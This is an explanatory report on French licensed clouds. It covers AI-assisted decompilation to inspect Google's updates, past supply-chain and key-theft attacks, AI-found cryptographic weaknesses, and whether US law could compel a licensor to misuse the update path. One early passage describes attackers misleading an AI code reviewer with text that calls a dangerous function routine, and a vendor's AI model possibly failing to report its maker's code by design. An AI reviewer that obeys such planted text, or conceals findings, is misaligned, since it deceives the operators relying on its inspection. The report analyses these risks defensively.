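Binary analysis became much easier in 2026. On 15 October decomp.dev, a website for people who reconstruct the source code of video games, announced that it was closing because of AI. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes its administrator, known as Encounter, as saying that a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years, and that the newest AI models greatly speed this up with human guidance and review. Encounter found these models much better at following complex directions and writing natural code. McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the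 latest casualty of AI* that some other groups have also given up.

These hobbyists practise "matching" decompilation, which means writing source code that compiles into exactly the original binary. This work suits AI agents because a program can automatically check each attempt against the original, so an agent can keep trying until every byte matches.

S3NS could use the same technique to turn Google's binaries into readable code and compare the result with the source that Google provides. Code that appeared only in the binary would be a reason to investigate, even without a reproducible build. AI could also describe what changed between two versions, which would let a small team examine far more updates.

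Recognising hostile code is harder to automate than reconstructing it. An agent could reproduce a backdoor perfectly and pass the matching test without anyone learning that it was a backdoor. Attackers, unlike most game programmers, may also try to deceive whoever takes their code apart. They can mislead an AI reviewer, for instance, by adding text that describes a dangerous function as a routine check.

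Attackers can use the same tools to search a cloud's software for flaws, much as some players, Koebler notes, decompile games to find glitches that help them finish faster. Security fixes are especially useful to attackers because comparing the old and new binaries reveals what the supplier repaired. Faster decompilation gives attackers more time to target operators that have not yet installed the fix, including any still testing it in quarantine.

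Whether inspectors or attackers gain more depends on who has the files. Google does not publish its control plane binaries, so S3NS's inspectors can study them more easily than most attackers can. But server makers offer much of their firmware for download, and anyone can get the open-source databases that customers run. S3NS has no advantage with that software and needs to install fixes quickly.

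If S3NS uses AI to inspect Google's updates, it also has to choose whose model to trust. A Google model might fail to report certain code in Google's software, through a shared weakness or by design. Running a second model from another company, such as France's Mistral, would reduce this risk, much as Wheeler uses a second compiler to check the first.

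## How attackers have used vendors' build systems and signing keys

Hostile code can carry a vendor's genuine signature if an attacker corrupts the software before the vendor signs it. An attacker who steals the signing key can sign any file without access to the build system. Some keys sign login tickets instead of software, and an attacker who steals one can log in as somebody else. An attacker without a key can still forge signatures by breaking the signature scheme, the mathematical method that ties a signature to a key. Google's researchers were able to forge signatures for AMD's microcode this way because AMD had applied its scheme badly.

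### SolarWinds

The American company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that monitors an organisation's network. Hackers were inside SolarWinds' own network by September 2019, and the company has never established for certain how they got in. They planted a program on the build system. While Orion was compiling, this program replaced one source file with a malicious version, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the resulting software, and customers downloaded it as an ordinary update from March 2020. The US government later attributed the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

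Up to 18,000 customers installed the hostile code. The hackers then broke further into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The US Justice Department noticed suspicious traffic from its Orion server in May 2020 and brought in outside investigators, who did not find the backdoor in the update. The security company FireEye found it in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. One clue was that somebody had registered a second phone to confirm an employee's logins.

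If the same thing happened to a component that Google compiles for S3NS, a rebuild from source would expose the change. Watching the new version run might not expose it, because the malicious code in Orion stayed idle for up to two weeks and then disguised its traffic as Orion's usual reports to SolarWinds. A quarantine of a few days would probably have missed that code unless the testers had moved the system clocks forward.

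The firewall would have been more useful than the quarantine. In a 2021 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA agreed that blocking all outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralised the malware. S3NS has to keep a list of authorised network flows, so similar code could have entered its cloud but would have had trouble receiving commands or sending out data. An attacker inside Google could get around this by collecting data from the reports that S3NS allows to go to Google. Code with built-in instructions to destroy data would not need a connection.

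Separate identity keys would have made little difference, because at several victims the hackers used their foothold to steal the key that signed the victim's own login tickets.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful improvements and gained the authority to publish releases. In February and March 2024, this person published two releases with a backdoor. The backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service on some Linux systems.

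The attacker was the publisher that users trusted, and so didn't need to steal a key or break into a build system. The malicious releases were available for about five weeks and reached mainly the test versions of a few Linux distributions. No victims are known. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

Local compilation would have defeated the SolarWinds attack but could have failed against the XZ Utils backdoor. Jia Tan hid the hostile code in files that looked like test data, and put the instruction that activated it in the release package but not in the public code repository. An operator that compiled the package would have built the backdoor into its own copy. Someone who read only the repository would have missed that instruction, but comparing the repository with the package would have revealed it.

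An operator that waited two months before installing non-urgent versions would never have run the backdoor. Such a delay does little harm with a compression tool, but it is dangerous when the new version also closes a security hole. S3NS's comparison of old and new behaviour might have caught the slower logins if it measured login times. S3NS's own identity keys would not have helped, because the backdoor accepted the attacker's key before the normal login check. The attacker would still have had to reach the login service over the network. ANSSI keeps administration interfaces off public networks, so an attacker would have needed to be inside S3NS's network already to use the backdoor.

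### The Bybit theft

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit's staff approved transfers with a web program from another company, Safe. The thieves took over a Safe developer's computer and used that access to alter the program on Safe's server.

The altered program behaved normally for Safe's other customers. When Bybit's staff approved a routine transfer, their screens showed the transfer they expected, but they were authorising a change that gave the thieves control of the funds. The hostile code was in place for about two days, and the thieves removed it within minutes of the theft. Bybit learned of the attack when the money left. Investigators later found the altered program in a public web archive that had happened to save a copy.

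This case is instructive for licensed clouds because the attackers used a supplier's software to target one customer. Bybit's browsers loaded whatever was on Safe's server that day, with no checkpoint in between. A local operator that served its own approved copy would have closed this direct route, and the thieves would have had to get the altered program through an inspection. Quarantine tests would have shown nothing unusual because they would not have used Bybit's account, but a comparison with the previous version would have shown new code containing Bybit's account address.

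Google's compiled programs are harder to read than a web page's code, so an attacker could better hide a customer's name in them. If any Microsoft 365 page loaded code directly from Microsoft's servers, that code would not pass through Bleu, so Bleu's customers would have a problem closer to Bybit's.

### Storm-0558

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group with links to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023 it broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

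The group did this without a hostile update. It forged login tickets with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tickets for consumer accounts. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so altogether after one replacement contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old.

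The key should have given access only to consumer mail. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business keys through a common service. Its software library checked that the signature on a sign-in token was valid, but not whether the key was meant for that type of account. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the mail system's developers assumed the library checked both. As a result, business mailboxes accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

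Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 it named a crash dump as the most probable source. In November it told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct its public account until March 2024. Microsoft still thinks the most likely explanation is that operational errors let the key leave its secure environment and the group found it through an engineer's account. The group compromised an engineer's account in 2021, but Microsoft has no direct evidence linking that intrusion to the key.

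The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the attack. The department's security team had written a rule that raised an alert when an unfamiliar program opened a mailbox. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence, which few of the other victims had. After Microsoft cancelled the key, its investigators could treat any further use of it as hostile, which helped them trace the group's activity.

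Separate identity keys help most clearly against this kind of theft. If Bleu creates its own keys and its systems accept no others, a key stolen from Microsoft in the United States will not open a mailbox at Bleu. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended going further and giving each customer a separate key, so that one theft would expose only one customer.

Microsoft already had separate keys for consumers and businesses, but a mistake in its software defeated the separation. Bleu runs Microsoft's software and could inherit a similar mistake. It could test for this by trying to log in to every service with tickets signed by the wrong keys, which each service should refuse. A quarantine that looked only for hostile code would have passed the faulty mail system, because the flaw was an honest error by its developers.

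The design of the identity service also affects what a thief can do with a stolen signing key. After a Chinese hacking campaign in 2009 that the board connects with Storm-0558, Google rebuilt its identity system to rely as much as possible on tickets that the system records in a database when it issues them. A forged ticket has no entry in the database, so the system can reject it even if the signature is valid. If S3NS's version works the same way, a thief with S3NS's signing key would also have to tamper with the database.

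An operator that runs its own identity service also has to replace keys regularly, store them in isolated hardware and keep logs long enough to trace a theft, all of which Microsoft did badly. The board suggested keeping those logs for at least two years after a key expires. In 2023 only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. In a separate cloud the operator would have to identify them, and the licensor's investigators might not be allowed to see the logs they needed to help.

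### The theft of Microsoft's source code

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, had broken into its corporate email after guessing the password of an old test account. Nearly two months later it added that the group had also entered some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems, which the Cyber Safety Review Board noted with concern. Microsoft said it had found no evidence of a compromise in the systems it hosts for customers. The US government attributes Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, which it also holds responsible for the SolarWinds attack.

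Stealing a vendor's source code makes it easier for a thief to find flaws, and the thief can keep searching long after losing access to the vendor's network. Reading the code does not let the thief change an update. A partner-run installation cannot prevent such a theft, and it probably shares many of the flaws because it runs much of the same software. However, its separate network can make a flawed service harder to reach.

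Stolen files are more immediately useful to attackers if they contain passwords or keys. Microsoft said Midnight Blizzard was trying to use secrets it had found, including some that customers had sent to Microsoft by email. Bleu's production keys should not be in Microsoft's repositories, but a Bleu engineer could paste a password into a support request. Bleu would then have to replace that password as soon as it learned of a break-in at Microsoft.

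S3NS's access to Google's source code helps it inspect updates, but it also means that someone could steal the code from S3NS. With nearly 200 employees, S3NS may be an easier target than Google. The risk is smaller if S3NS's staff can read the code only on isolated machines and cannot take copies away.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

On 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and did not mention code signing, so their statement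 does not show that anyone can now forge a software update.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other people's suggestions about which algorithms the two companies meant. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume the findings affect RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred a possible attack on 256-bit elliptic curves from the algorithms the US National Security Agency (NSA) had flagged. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. A new attack can be far faster than earlier ones and still too slow to use.

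These suggestions would matter for licensed clouds if they proved correct, because vendors commonly sign code with RSA or elliptic curves. An attacker who broke either scheme could calculate the secret signing key from the public key, which is stored on every machine that checks signatures. Having a different key from Google's would not protect S3NS from this attack if both keys used the broken scheme.

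A July 2026 attack on HAWK, another signature scheme, gives an idea of what a full break involves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, which was designed to resist quantum computers. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack takes a few hours on a weaker version of HAWK, and anyone can check that it recovers keys and signs messages of the attacker's choice. The attack did not affect any production system.

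An attacker who forged an update would still have to deliver it. At S3NS, the file would have to pass the gateway and quarantine or come from someone already inside the production network. Forged login tickets would avoid that obstacle because an attacker could present them wherever customers log in.

Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered in 2012, could pose as a Windows update. Its makers had exploited a weakness in MD5, an old method of computing fingerprints of files, to forge a Microsoft certificate. Cryptographers had shown in 2004 that two different files could be given the same MD5 fingerprint, but one of Microsoft's services was still signing certificates with MD5 years later.

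### Keys fixed in hardware

When a server starts, its first signature check usually runs from read-only memory inside a chip. The maker stores a public key or its fingerprint there during manufacture. Neither the maker nor the operator can rewrite it later, which protects it from attackers but makes it hard to replace.

Some chips can store several keys, so the maker can disable a stolen one and switch to a spare. This does not help if someone breaks the signature scheme, because the spare keys normally use the same scheme and the program that checks signatures is in read-only memory. A firmware update could add a newer check to the later stages of startup, but an attacker who could forge the first stage would leave that check out.

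The new signatures are also much larger. An ML-DSA-87 signature, which uses a post-quantum scheme approved by the US standards agency NIST, is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A chip designed for the smaller size may have no room for the larger one. The only complete remedy is then to replace the chip, but operators often keep servers for five years or more.

In an advisory on 2 December, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to start by identifying equipment they cannot patch and deciding what to do about it (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

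### The move to post-quantum signatures

Anthropic and OpenAI say that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses they found. Two days before the US agencies' announcement, however, Anthropic had published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Otto reports that the company saw no practical break but had become somewhat less confident in the scheme over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its standards.

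Software and firmware can use signature schemes that do not depend on that mathematics. The NSA approves two of them, LMS and XMSS, for US national security systems, as slides by Stern (2026) show. Both build signatures from a hash function, a fingerprint calculation that signed code already relies on. An LMS key consists of a fixed number of one-time keys, and the signer must never reuse one, because reuse could allow forgeries. One standard key size provides about 33 million signatures, which would last S3NS more than six years if it signed five million components a year. Restoring the signing system from a backup would be risky, however, because the restored copy could reuse one-time keys.

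Vendors have announced more about their general plans for post-quantum migration than about code signing. Google and Microsoft were among eight companies that supported a faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which gives no dates. Otto reports that Google has set a target of 2029, a year before the new US federal deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Google began offering post-quantum signatures to users of its key management service in 2025, at first as a preview, and Microsoft has added them to the cryptographic library that Windows uses. Customers can sign their own files with these tools, but this does not show that Google or Microsoft signs cloud updates that way.

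From 1 January 2027, products newly bought for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The rule does not bind S3NS or Bleu, but it gives makers of processors and network equipment a reason to support these algorithms in products they also sell in Europe. S3NS could adopt a quantum-resistant signing key for its cloud software itself if the code that checks its signatures supports the new algorithm, but Google probably writes that code. For firmware, the change depends on each chip maker. An operator ordering graphics servers now will probably still be running them after 2030, so it has reason to ask which signature algorithms their read-only startup code accepts.

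## Whether US law could compel a licensor to use the update path

A US order could demand that Google or Microsoft hand over data it already holds or controls, or that it write or sign software that makes other data reachable. US courts routinely enforce the first kind of order, but no appeals court has publicly decided whether they can make a company write and sign new software. No order of either kind is publicly known for data in S3NS or Bleu.

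### Data the licensor already holds

The CLOUD Act of March 2018 requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores that data. The Act ended a dispute over whether a US warrant applied to emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. An appeal court had sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the Supreme Court was considering the case when Congress changed the law. To get the content of messages or files, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the messages or files contain evidence of a crime.

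The Act does not define control. In other disputes over documents, some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain them, while others ask whether it has the practical ability to do so. Google would meet either test for a file stored in its own Paris cloud region.

For a file at S3NS, Google seems to meet neither. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, Google Cloud's public affairs director, testified under oath on 13 May 2026 that Thales alone makes the decisions there. He said Google has a 5% stake and an observer's seat, but no vote or veto (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Patience had reported an estimated stake of about 20%. Neither stake would give Google an obvious right to demand customers' files.

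Prosecutors might still argue that Google has the practical ability to obtain the file, because it could ship an update containing code that copies it. Google could reply that S3NS must first approve the update and would never knowingly approve one that did this. A court would have to read "control" very broadly to include an ability that depends on deceiving another company. But no public ruling deals with a software licensor in this position.

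A US court could order Google to produce whatever S3NS has already sent it, such as an error log or a support ticket, because Google possesses that data. The controls on outbound data therefore also offer legal protection, since Google cannot hand over details that S3NS removed before sending a report.

Two independent legal opinions address how far the CLOUD Act reaches in Europe. Scholars at the University of Cologne wrote one for the German interior ministry, and it became public in December 2025. They concluded that control of the data matters more than its location, so an American parent company may have to produce data that its European subsidiary stores. They also doubted that encryption removes the risk entirely, because a US court might penalise a provider for giving up access to data it expected to have to produce. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote the other for the Dutch cybersecurity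 centre in 2022 and concluded that the Act can also apply to European companies with sufficient contact with the United States.

Both opinions deal mainly with companies that hold or control data, so they support criticism of ordinary American clouds more than of licensed ones. The Dutch opinion also raises the question of whether US courts could reach the operators. Bleu avoids customers outside the EU for this reason, but its shareholders Orange and Capgemini do business in the United States, as does S3NS's parent, Thales. A US court might try to reach an operator through these French companies. Patience reports that S3NS's managers say they would reject such a request. EU data protection law would support them where personal data is involved, because it does not recognise a foreign court's order to transfer such data unless an international agreement provides for it.

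An American provider can ask a US court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act's procedure for this covers only countries that have signed a special agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. France has not signed one, so the provider would have to rely on comity, a general principle under which US courts weigh another country's interests against those of the United States. Microsoft told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that it uses this argument.

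### Section 702 orders

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is for gathering intelligence, so the government does not have to suspect a crime. The US attorney general and the director of national intelligence can authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States for up to a year at a time. A special court reviews the programme's rules in secret but does not approve each target. The government sends directives to communications companies, which must provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary". A company can challenge a directive before the same court.

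An official in a French ministry or an engineer at an aircraft manufacturer could be a lawful target. Microsoft could supply that person's messages if they were in an ordinary Microsoft mailbox. But if the mailbox were at Bleu and Microsoft had no access to it, a directive for existing data would produce little. To get the messages, the government would have to argue that "assistance" includes making the mailbox accessible.

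In 2024 Congress extended section 702 to most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The law already covered Google and Microsoft, so the change matters more for other American suppliers to a licensed cloud, such as a company that maintains its servers.

The 2024 law extended section 702 only until April 2026. Philippe Latombe, the MP who chairs the French inquiry, said on 13 May that Congress was debating FISA again. The outcome of that debate, and therefore the section's status in late 2026, is unconfirmed. Even if the section lapsed, surveillance could continue under existing directives until the authorisation behind them expired, up to a year after it began.

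### Orders to write or sign software

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from certain phones. The judges considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavily the order burdened it and whether the FBI needed its help.

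In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California used the Act to order Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. The order required Apple to write a version of the phone's operating system without the limits on guessing passcodes, and to sign it, because the phone would load only software with Apple's signature.

Apple estimated that writing the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that Congress had never given courts this power, that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech, and that the software would endanger its other customers. The government replied that Apple could limit the software to one phone and keep it on its own premises. It also suggested that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key if it preferred not to write the software itself.

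The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because someone else had offered a way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case. By then, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused to make Apple unlock a drug dealer's phone, ruling that the Act did not allow it. The government challenged that decision but withdrew when it obtained the passcode. Neither dispute reached an appeals court.

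In 2003, an appeals court ruled against the FBI, which had made a company turn its in-car emergency phone service into a listening device. The court ruled on the narrow ground that the surveillance stopped the service from working for the customer. A hidden change to a cloud might leave the cloud working normally, so the ruling would not necessarily protect a licensor.

An order to plant code in an update for S3NS would be harder to justify than the order against Apple. The FBI had the iPhone and a warrant to search it. An American warrant does not normally authorise a search of a server in France, and the All Writs Act supports only powers a court already has. If Google does not control the data, it is hard to see which valid warrant the order would support.

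Google's staff would also have to mislead S3NS about what the update did. They could face prosecution in France for fraudulent access to a computer system, an offence that ANSSI tells operators to take into account. A US court could issue the order despite the conflict with French law, but Google would have a much stronger objection than Apple had.

Section 702 is the more worrying route because "assistance" is a broad word and the court that interprets it sits in secret. In written answers to US senators in 2017, intelligence officials said the government had not so far asked the court to make a provider alter its encryption, but they did not rule out asking in future. Whether the court has since allowed such an order is not public.

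The government could also ask for a signing key, as it suggested in the Apple case. In 2013 it ordered the email company Lavabit to hand over the key that protected all its customers' connections. Lavabit's owner closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalties for resisting the order but did not decide whether the demand was lawful, because Lavabit had raised its main arguments too late.

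A US agency with Google's signing key could write its own update, but it would face the same obstacles at S3NS as someone who had stolen the key: the gateway, the quarantine and possibly a second signature from S3NS.

### What a secret order would change

S3NS relies partly on Google to explain what has changed in each update, and if Google were under a secret order, it might have to give a false or incomplete explanation. The engineer who answers S3NS's question might not know the real reason for the change. The order's secrecy would not give Google an account at S3NS or a way around quarantine.

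If an order were secret, the operator and the customer would not know to contest it, so only the licensor could. Microsoft promises its customers that it will challenge government demands in court, and in that case the promise would be the customer's main legal protection.

Secrecy also limits what a company's French executives can testify to. Geraud de Lescazes told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that American rules prevent Google from discussing FISA orders. Google publishes only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and its French staff know nothing more precise. So even an honest denial from them would not rule out an order to the parent company.

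The lack of any known order against a licensed cloud is weak evidence for the same reason. These services are also new, so any order has had little time to become known.

In early 2025 the press reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to make its users' encrypted backups accessible. Apple then withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers. This is the clearest public example of a secret order to change a product. British law explicitly lets ministers demand technical capabilities of this kind, but the United States has no equally explicit law for cloud software.

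### The companies' testimony

Much of the public argument about US access relies on sworn statements about products other than partner-run clouds. The best-known statement came from Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, at a Senate inquiry on 10 June 2025. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data held by Microsoft under public contracts would never go to the US government without French approval. Carniaux said no, but added that such a transfer had never happened. The question was about Microsoft's own services, which public bodies buy through the state purchasing agency, not about Bleu.

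The witnesses at the Assemblée nationale hearing of 13 May 2026 spoke about both ordinary and licensed clouds. They included Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, and Arnaud David of Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Witness | Product | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carniaux, Microsoft (2025) | Microsoft's own services for public bodies | Could not guarantee that data would never go to US authorities |
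| De Bilbao, Microsoft (2026) | Microsoft's own cloud | No disclosure from European public administrations; one case involving a private company in three years |
| De Bilbao, Microsoft (2026) | Any cloud with SecNumCloud certification | Microsoft is unable to supply the data |
| Geraud de Lescazes, Google (2026) | Google's own cloud | Google cooperates with judges, including American ones |
| Geraud de Lescazes, Google (2026) | S3NS | Google leaves updates in quarantine and does not know what happens next |
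| David, AWS (2026) | AWS's own cloud | AWS has given the US government no data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States |

Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked whether the companies would have to hand over French data if a judge upheld a US demand. Google's witness said the company follows judges' orders. De Bilbao and David described their legal challenges and technical safeguards without answering yes or no. Chatelain took that as a yes. She was surely right, because a company that has lost its last appeal must comply or face penalties.

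David argued that a company can only hand over data it is technically able to obtain. Latombe was sceptical of the companies' assurances and pointed out that the CLOUD Act and FISA would serve no purpose if US orders never produced any data. David's principle is sound for data that is out of reach, but it is a stronger argument for a licensed cloud than for AWS's own. AWS both writes the software for its European sovereign cloud and runs it, so no independent operator stands between its programmers and the machines.

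Geraud de Lescazes gave the most detailed account of a licensed cloud. He confirmed that Thales alone decides whether to install an update, and said that Thales has added layers of security around Google's software that Google cannot access. Google would therefore have to plant hostile code without knowing all of Thales's defences, although it would know its own software very well.

Microsoft's statements about Bleu are less informative. De Bilbao said Microsoft was only a technology supplier, with no shares in Bleu and no operational control. She said Bleu's cloud services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. But Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology and cybersecurity director, said he did not have details of how Bleu had implemented the system. He also confirmed that Bleu was still waiting for its SecNumCloud qualification, so de Bilbao's answer about certified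 clouds did not yet apply to Bleu.

None of these answers addresses a US order to change an update. Geraud de Lescazes explains what S3NS could do about such an update, but not whether Google would have to write it.

### Requirement 19.6.c and how ANSSI reads it

Under requirement 19.6.c, a non-EU supplier must not have "la possibilité technique d'obtenir les données", the technical possibility of obtaining the data. This applies regardless of what foreign law allows, so a licensor that complies should have no data to hand over, even under a valid order.

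Whether an update the operator may refuse meets this requirement depends on what counts as a technical possibility. On a strict reading, Google has that possibility whenever it can write code that might pass inspection, run beside customers' data and send some of it out. On a looser reading, the requirement forbids only standing access, such as an administrator account, a network connection or a copy of a key. A harmful update would then count as an attack for the operator to stop, and the licensor would still comply.

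ANSSI appears to use the looser reading. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that SecNumCloud allows foreign technology if a European operator controls it. He said suppliers in such a cloud have no access to data and no role in daily operation. The qualification requires a European operator, he said, because it relies on the operator to protect data from others.

He contrasts clouds with 5G mobile networks, where the supplier has to work directly on the network, which led ANSSI to conclude that France had to exclude certain suppliers. With a cloud, a European company can run foreign technology without the supplier's direct involvement. On this view, daily updates do not count as direct involvement, presumably because S3NS decides whether to install them.

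Only the looser reading is practical because, as Strubel pointed out, every qualified cloud uses some non-European technology, and a strict reading could disqualify them all. But "no technical possibility" is then a stronger guarantee than an inspection can establish.

Strubel also argued that protection from foreign law has to be all or nothing, and criticised rating systems that give a cloud a good score while leaving it fully exposed. An all-or-nothing test makes sense for deciding whose courts can give orders to the operator. The chance of catching a hostile update, however, is a matter of degree, and the qualification gives no estimate of it.

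Official descriptions of the protection vary in strength. The government replied to Latombe in June 2023 that the rules guaranteed sensitive data "immunity" from extraterritorial laws. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 56* (2025) records Strubel telling the foreign affairs committee in May 2025 that European operators using American technology guarantee exposure only to European law. The decision ANSSI issued to S3NS says only that the service offers protection, and this wording fits the evidence best.

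Microsoft's De Bilbao said the company cannot supply data when the customer holds the encryption key. This is true of stored files. However, Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that encryption does not protect against the CLOUD Act, because a cloud also needs the key to process data. He is right about files in use, and he does not think confidential computing is reliable or widely usable enough to protect them.

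Assessors can check many parts of 19.6.c directly by looking for supplier accounts, network connections and keys, and ANSSI requires the operator's contracts with third parties to give assessors audit rights. But the operator's three-year audit programme must include source code only where the operator has developed software itself. A cloud could pass those checks without anyone having audited the licensor's code for a hidden function.

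### Critics in parliament and the cloud industry

Latombe raised the risk of the update path in *Offre Google Cloud-Thales*, a written question of July 2022, years before S3NS qualified. He asked how Thales would keep backdoors from giving American agencies indirect access to data. He had heard that S3NS would have three days to check each version after Google's public release, and he wrote that this would be far too little if Google delivered several months' work by hundreds of engineers at once.

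The government took eleven months to reply. It listed the ownership limits and said S3NS would have to meet all of ANSSI's requirements, but did not answer the questions about backdoors or the three days. S3NS has since described its quarantine and its access to source code, which addresses part of the criticism. It has not said how long an inspection takes or how often inspections would catch a deliberate backdoor.

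Latombe also argued that S3NS would fall under the CLOUD Act if Google controlled it in practice. Google's sworn statement that it has a 5% stake and no veto makes such control unlikely. The broader complaint in another written question in the Assemblée nationale is that Bleu and S3NS look French but still depend on American technology. This is true, but dependence on a company's technology does not in itself give that company's government legal access to the data.

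In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2026), Philippe Miltin, who runs the French cloud company Outscale, distinguished between legal dependence on a foreign authority, operational dependence on outside staff and technological dependence on closed software. He said that the qualification of the first hybrid cloud, meaning S3NS, had moved the debate towards technological dependence and the risk of losing service. He did not say that US law reaches data at S3NS, although Outscale competes with S3NS and would benefit if buyers rejected American software.

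Customers can ask for more than the companies have published, because ANSSI requires the operator to give them its assessment of the risk that their data could fall under non-EU law. The operator must also tell customers within a month about any legal, organisational or technical change that could affect compliance with section 19.6. A secret order to Google would not trigger such a notice unless S3NS found out about it. A customer could therefore ask whether the assessment covers a licensor acting under an order it cannot disclose.

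## Delayed updates, a vendor cut-off and source-code escrow

The US government could harm a licensed cloud by forbidding Google or Microsoft to send it updates, without needing any hidden code. The cloud would keep running, but the vendor would no longer fix the flaws that researchers and attackers kept finding. Quarantine causes a milder version of this problem, because a flaw stays open while S3NS examines the update that fixes it.

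### How long an update can wait

At the Assemblée nationale hearing of 13 May 2026, Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, said ANSSI estimates that attackers take five days on average to find and exploit an unpatched flaw. Other specialists had told her it takes 24 hours.

Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that attackers exploit a third of published flaws on the first day. He probably meant a third of the flaws that attackers ever exploit. A third of the 50,000 flaws published a year would be more than 16,000, while CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws held only about 1,500 at the end of 2025, four years after it opened. If ANSSI's five-day average covers the same flaws, attackers take about seven and a half days on average to exploit the other two thirds. A three-day quarantine would then often be short enough for those, but not for the flaws that attackers exploit on the first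 day.

Neither S3NS nor Bleu has published how long it takes to approve an update. The only public figure is three days, which Latombe cited as hearsay in a 2022 question to the Assemblée nationale. He counted from Google's public release, so the delay would matter less if Google gave S3NS the fix before anyone published the flaw. Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that when Google finds an urgent flaw itself, it puts the fix in quarantine. Thales can then assign more engineers to check it faster.

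The benefit of delaying an update depends on what is wrong with it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file of 19 July 2024 after 78 minutes, but the file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines grounded planes and hospitals cancelled operations, according to the inquiry's final report, the Assemblée nationale's *Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique* (2026). Because computers crashed soon after loading the file, running it on a few test machines for an hour would have exposed the fault.

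Deliberately malicious code can take much longer to have a visible effect. The malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion stayed idle for up to two weeks, nearly three times ANSSI's average of five days. An operator that delayed updates long enough to see such code act would leave many known flaws unpatched.

Testing therefore catches most accidental faults in the first few hours, and a longer wait helps mainly against sabotage. It makes sense to test a fix for an actively exploited flaw for a few hours and then install it in stages, while an update that only adds features can wait for weeks.

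### How a cut-off could happen

The most direct route is an export control barring American companies from supplying software, maintenance and support to European buyers. De Bilbao of Microsoft France told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that this was extremely unlikely and cutting off Europe would be suicidal for the company. In its final report, the inquiry accepts that the companies have no interest in a cut-off, because Europe may provide about a third of their revenue. But it doubts that they could disobey a federal order, and the Assemblée nationale notes that even large European banks comply with American sanctions.

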